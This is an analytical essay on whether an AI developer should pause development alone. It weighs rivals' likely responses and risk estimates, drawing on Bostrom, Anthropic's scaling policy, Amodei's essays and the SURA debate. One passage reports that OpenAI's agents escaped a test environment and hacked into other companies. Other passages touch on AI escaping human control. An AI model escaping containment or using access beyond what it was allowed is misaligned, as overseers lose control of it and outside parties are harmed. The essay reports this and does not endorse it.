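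A leader may also gain from a temporary pause that nobody else joins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower gets about four fifths of its initial progress by learning from the leader. It slows as it catches up because there is less left to learn, so it needs about 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped. If the leader spends those 12 months on safety research and then resumes, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls only slightly further, to 27%.

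This result for unilateral restraint depends on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its AI, perhaps because it can use that AI to stop the other country's programme. A joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe with this assumption and a 79% chance without it. A company has much less power than a government to stop its rivals, so the more pessimistic assumption fits companies better.

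The effect of restraint also depends on its timing. Gan finds that some rules that slow the leader late in development lower the risk from its own AI but raise the global risk, because the follower can catch up at a point when both have very capable AI.

The developer's gain from the time also depends on how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a pause stops the danger of training stronger models, but existing models remain in use and can still cause harm. The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed safety limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take at least 17 months if a company used all its computing power for safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, longer than the 30 months that the same proposal allows for all of development.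 Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

Safety research during a pause can lower the risk even after the developer resumes. If the pause lasts long enough to halve the developer's own risk, from 3 points to 1.5, the break-even value of *x* falls from 5 points to about 3.1. If the developer shared its findings, the rivals' risk could fall too, but the rivals might respond by racing faster. In Gan's model of three companies, faster racing cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain from more productive safety research.

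### When to pause and whose lives count

So far the calculation has ignored what people lose if useful AI arrives later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes that loss the centre of the problem. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and Bostrom thinks it could cure ageing and disease. He supposes that people now alive have 40 more years on average without it and would have about 1,400 with it. Launching it at once then raises their life expectancy if

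(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if the risk is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. When people can wait for safety to improve, Bostrom often recommends a delay, usually of no more than a few years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly and pointless if it improves very slowly. He prefers to pause just after developers have built a system capable of general human-level work but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then learn much faster by studying the system itself than they can from its weaker predecessors. They could also test it, and launch sooner if it passed or later if it failed.

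Bostrom's conclusions depend on counting only people who already exist. He cites 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of a world population of 8 billion. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. The reduction must be larger in his models, because everyone in them has a one in 40 chance of dying each year.

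If future people count equally, a year's delay has to lower the chance of extinction by only about six in a billion to be worthwhile. This assumes that 10 million billion future lives are at stake, the estimate used earlier for nuclear war. On Roberts's view, people who never come to exist lose nothing that counts, so the delay would still have to lower the chance by about 0.8 percentage points. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges that Bostrom set aside the analysis from the standpoint of humanity's long-term survival, and that it might never get done.

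The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reached a more cautious result for humanity as a whole, finding that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble. It also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Even among people now alive, Bostrom expects the old and the sick to favour an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Age alone does not determine what people want, though. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for speeding up abhorrent.

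Bostrom's argument has much less force against a unilateral pause than against a worldwide one, because he assumes a decision-maker who controls when superintelligence arrives, which a single developer usually does not. If the developer's rivals carry on and launch on schedule, its pause delays neither the cures nor the danger from their AI.

Delay matters mainly if the rivals follow. In the worked example there is a 20% chance that they do, so if the pause then delayed superintelligence by a year, the expected loss of life would be about 12 million. When *x* is 2.5, the pause also lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction saves an expected 160 million people now alive. Counting the delay lowers the break-even value of *x* only from 5 points to about 4.8. A longer delay would cause more deaths, but the rivals' response would still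 matter far more than a year's wait for the cures.

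## What developers and critics say a unilateral pause would do

In the worked example, a pause lowers total risk unless the risk from the rivals that carry on rises by more than 5 percentage points. AI companies and their critics argued throughout 2026 about how rivals would respond, mostly without giving numbers.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its first policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised that, whatever other companies did, it would pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger and it did not have adequate safeguards ready.

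Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its reason, given in the introduction to the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

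This is a claim that *x*, the rise in the rivals' risk, would be large. Anthropic gives no figure for it. In the worked example, the rivals' risk would have to rise by more than half, from 10% to over 15%, before the pause did more harm than good. But a company that is safer than its rivals removes less danger by stopping. If Anthropic's own models account for 1 point of risk instead of 3, a rise of 2.5 points is enough. The argument is therefore strongest for the most careful company in the industry, so any company that believes it is the most careful may find it tempting.

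The worry about safety research is less convincing, because a company that stops building more capable models can still study the ones it has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a developer that paused would have plenty to study, at least until its models fell far behind the most dangerous ones.

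When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that one company might be unable to build some of the old policy's safeguards. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A promise to pause until it had such security could have meant stopping for good. This concern about what a pause would sacrifice would apply even if *x* were zero. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gave the competitive reason, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

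Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has the danger under control, and that Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies when several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless, which is when Anthropic thinks a unilateral pause would backfire.

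These promises are also evidence about *q*, the chance that rivals follow. Suppose OpenAI paused while Google continued. Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its competitors were safe, so its policy would not require it to pause. If both paused, Anthropic might have a clear lead, in which case it would have to delay until it could make a strong case that its models were safe.

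### Coordination as a condition

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that criticised the essay, quotes its main passage. Anthropic thought an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing", but that without a global coordination mechanism, companies and governments would have to make safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. It wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but assumed that rivals would not slow down unless someone could check that everyone had.

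Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies also accepted that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down alone. They asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.

The Internet Governance Project is more pessimistic. It expects every government and company to have a strong incentive to break a moratorium, and points out that even if inspectors caught a large state cheating, nobody could force it to comply. But the group also rejects the idea that self-improving AI will lead to an all-powerful system. A company that agrees would see profit and little risk in breaking the moratorium, while one that expects a catastrophe to ruin it along with everyone else has much less to gain. The group's low estimate of *q* therefore depends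 partly on its low estimate of the danger, and an accident that raised its estimate of the danger should also raise its estimate of *q*.

One advantage of a unilateral pause over an agreement is that a company can stop without first agreeing on anything with its competitors. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) mentions the argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

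### The lead over China

Amodei proposed a three-step plan in his September essay. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democracies would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. But Amodei wanted the slowdown to be coordinated, so that it would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

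According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects pulled ahead, he expects them to run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The first danger is a larger *x*. The second resembles the fear of Soviet domination and belongs in the table's row for a less careful rival in the lead.

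In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

Amodei's argument about drones is about countries, so it could support comparing a pause to unilateral disarmament only if a whole country paused. The United States had no second nuclear arsenal to fall back on if it gave up the first, but it has more than one leading AI company. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be at work there, so the American lead would shrink by no more than the distance between Anthropic and the next American company.

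That distance is small. Amodei wrote in the November essay that American companies at the frontier are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he also put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. The table shows how much of each lead a pause would use up, assuming that the paused developer makes no progress, its rivals keep their present speed, and "a few months" means three.

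| Length of pause | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Six weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| Three months | 100% | 50% | 25% |

A company that paused for three months would probably lose its lead to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. Whether this matters depends on how careful that American company is. Someone who objects to a three-month pause by Anthropic because it would lose the lead therefore has to argue that OpenAI, Google or another American rival would be much more dangerous in that position. This is harder and less comfortable to argue than the danger of a Chinese company leading.

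The argument about China is stronger against a slowdown by the whole American industry. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes it even against Amodei's coordinated plan. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a small Chinese lead would amount to domination, because a country with a better model still needs factories, energy, minerals and trained engineers to use it, for example to build drones. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long.

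He also points out that Amodei says AI might escape human control, but assumes that China would keep control of it as a weapon. These two fears do conflict to some extent. The more likely a Chinese system is to escape control, the less likely it is to give China lasting power over anyone, so anyone who raises their estimate of *x* should lower their estimate of the chance of domination.

The United States appears to have more room to pause when its lead over China is measured by computing power rather than by the gap between models. Bauschard cites estimates that it has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although he notes that the counts depend on the definition of a data centre. The counts also don't measure the centres' size. If Chinese companies have far less computing power, they would find it harder to pull ahead after catching up. They could still catch up, because they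 can learn from published American work, and Axios reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap.

China's government has shown no wish to slow down. The Associated Press's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called Amodei's warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering". Singer thinks this stance reflects the current rivalry more than a permanent position and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That would be the clearest reason to raise *q* for China.

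Some Chinese researchers describe the AI race much as American researchers do. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or even sabotaged a training run, other companies' models "would develop all the same", so he had no choice but to join the arms race. His main fears are losing his profession and living in a world where a few companies control the best AI, and he especially does not want Anthropic to be one of them. Each side believes that the other would carry on and would be the worse winner. They cannot both be right about who would be worse, and both could be wrong that the other would carry on.

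### The argument for stopping anyway

In the autumn the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", advice to companies and their employees. In a later statement quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said he would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. Failing that, he would like the companies most concerned about safety to arrange one among themselves.

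The dispute is about what to do if both fail. In Alexander's "plan C", as *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes it, the careful companies would go as fast as they can, build dangerous AI well before anyone else, and use the time they had gained to make it safe. They would release it just before a less careful company caught up. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as the cruder plan of racing because "we are the good guys".

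*Three Points on AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, gives an economic reason for Alexander's view. Safety measures are costly, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks, as happened in the race model when the most able team dropped out. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If so, a pause now would remove little danger and would use up a lead that might be more valuable later.

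Plan C works only if the leader actually uses its lead for safety. In the race model it always does, because each company takes no more risk than it needs to win. Real companies also want revenue, and outsiders can't tell in advance whether they will stop. Plan C would be more believable if there were evidence that a leading company had given up a large part of its lead for safety, and much less believable if leaders turned out to have always found a reason to go on.

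Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacks a weak version of the proposal (*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*). In Irving's version, a company stops research on new capabilities, moves the staff to work on safety and its products, and resumes the research if nobody else pauses. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than finding a definition that every company accepts. Because its products keep bringing in money, it need not lose its staff and customers, so *x* should be smaller.

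Irving also denies that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. To keep such a promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, and companies seldom do that. His own version has some of the same difficulty, since the company would still have to decide whether its rivals had done enough for it to stay paused.

A similar proposal would have Anthropic stop capability work for three months, move everyone to safety research, let outsiders verify the pause and ask other companies to join. Its supporters hope that such a sacrifice would pressure OpenAI and Google and convince governments that the danger is real. One reply is that a company can do this only once. If it stops and nobody follows, it loses money and influence, and nobody will take its next announcement as seriously.

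If that is right, the timing matters a lot. Suppose *x* is 6 points, so that a full pause now raises the total risk from 13% to 13.8%. Suppose also that there is an even chance of a frightening but survivable accident, which would raise the chance that rivals follow from 20% to 50%. A pause after the accident would lower the risk to 10.5%. A company that pauses only if the accident happens faces an average risk of about 11.8%, ignoring the danger that builds up while it waits. But the company might wait too long, because the first serious accident could be the catastrophe itself.

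The reply is much weaker against short pauses. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 and its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, so a company can evidently stop more than once and start again.

Supporters also argue that if the leader stopped, its rivals would lose the research they copy. This would make *x* smaller or even negative. The argument is a good one for companies that are well behind, like the follower in Gan's two-country model. It is weaker when one of several leaders stops, because rivals could still copy research from the others.

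Some supporters do not base their case on how rivals would respond. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it. This rule is unconditional, so no observation about OpenAI or China would change it. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) presumes that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason not to. For Mowshowitz, a large enough *x* might in principle be such a reason. Häggström's rule is closer to the position of Grisez, who wanted the West to give up its deterrent even though he expected Soviet domination to follow.

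### Whether rivals follow

Rivals have followed Anthropic before, when doing so required little sacrifice. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy in 2023. Amodei describes one way this happens, which he calls a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

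Publishing a safety framework is a much smaller sacrifice than falling three months behind, so this history supports a high *q* only for small steps. The history also weakens the case for staying in front. Amodei admits that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not the leader, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to race for more capable AI as well. If Anthropic could keep most of its influence from second place, losing a few months would do less damage than the company's policy implies.

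Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of rival companies, including some of the largest in AI, supported Amodei's call in September. Parekh writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. Leicht noted a few days later that the rest of the industry had not yet engaged much with the substance of the call.

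Altman and Hassabis have mostly endorsed slowing down together, though supporters of a unilateral pause credit them with saying they would stop if others did. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

A company that sincerely promises to stop if all its rivals do may still continue when only one stops. Suppose three companies have each made that promise and one of them pauses. The other two are each waiting for the other to stop, so both continue and *q* is zero. If one of them had instead promised to stop as soon as any rival did, it would stop next, and the third would then have to keep its promise. Predicting whether a pause would spread therefore requires asking each company how many rivals would have to stop first, and which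 ones.

Axios quotes an OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, who compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The United States began that project largely because it feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. The case shows that a project can outlast the rivalry that started it, but it doesn't show that a rival's halt never matters, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

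OpenAI's pauses are the closest thing to a recent test of a unilateral pause, but they are a poor one. OpenAI stopped to improve the containment of its own models. In July it had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, and Altman said the breach forced it to pause training. A rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had a problem to fix and would soon resume training. The September pause lasted 11 days, which is too short for another company to rearrange its training schedule, or for outsiders to notice if it had.

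Anthropic delayed its next model a few weeks later, but this shouldn't be counted as a response to OpenAI. Amodei attributed the delay to security and alignment (the work of making models act as their developers intend) and said no incident had prompted it.

Governments might raise *q* by passing a law that forces rivals to slow down. In the worked example, if a costly pause made such a law likely enough to raise *q* from 20% to 30%, the break-even value of *x* would rise from 5 points to about 6.4. The best evidence that companies can influence a government in this way comes from April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Mythos had found security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper.

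Supporters of a pause as a costly signal can point out that Anthropic gave up revenue by holding the model back. But the administration may have reacted only to what the model could do, which a company can reveal without pausing. Washington at first dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a hoax, according to Parekh, but Amodei reports that a later White House accord recommended steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Supporters would have much better evidence if a law followed a real pause and its sponsors said they would not otherwise have proposed it.

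### Anthropic's delay as a test

Anthropic is now trying several small pauses of its own. Lotz reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Parekh adds that this moves the start from November to January at the earliest. Parekh also reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for 14 days for research on making later models more capable.

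Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models remain before the point of no return, 14-day waits would gain only 84 days. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, roughly the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. The voluntary 14-day wait is therefore far too short for his purpose unless it leads to something longer, and its value depends almost entirely on *q*.

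The six-week delay is a better test of how rivals respond than OpenAI's pauses were, because Anthropic chose, announced and explained it. Amodei called it "very substantial" in such a close race. If another company now delays a training run without having had its own accident, and embedded evaluators confirm the delay, opponents of a unilateral pause should raise their estimate of *q*. If rivals shorten their safety testing to exploit Anthropic's delay, or if Anthropic's customers and researchers move to less careful companies, supporters should raise their estimate of *x*. Six weeks may still be too short to prompt either response, and rivals who expect Anthropic to resume in January have little reason to change their plans.

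The developer's rivals may well not respond to its pause. In the worked example, this favours pausing, because the developer removes its own 3 points of risk and adds none elsewhere. Leicht would expect a smaller gain, because he thinks that if even one major developer refused to join the others in slowing down, "we still face almost as much risk". This implies that the danger comes mainly from whichever developer goes furthest. If he is right, a pause that rivals ignore hardly reduces the risk, though it doesn't increase it.
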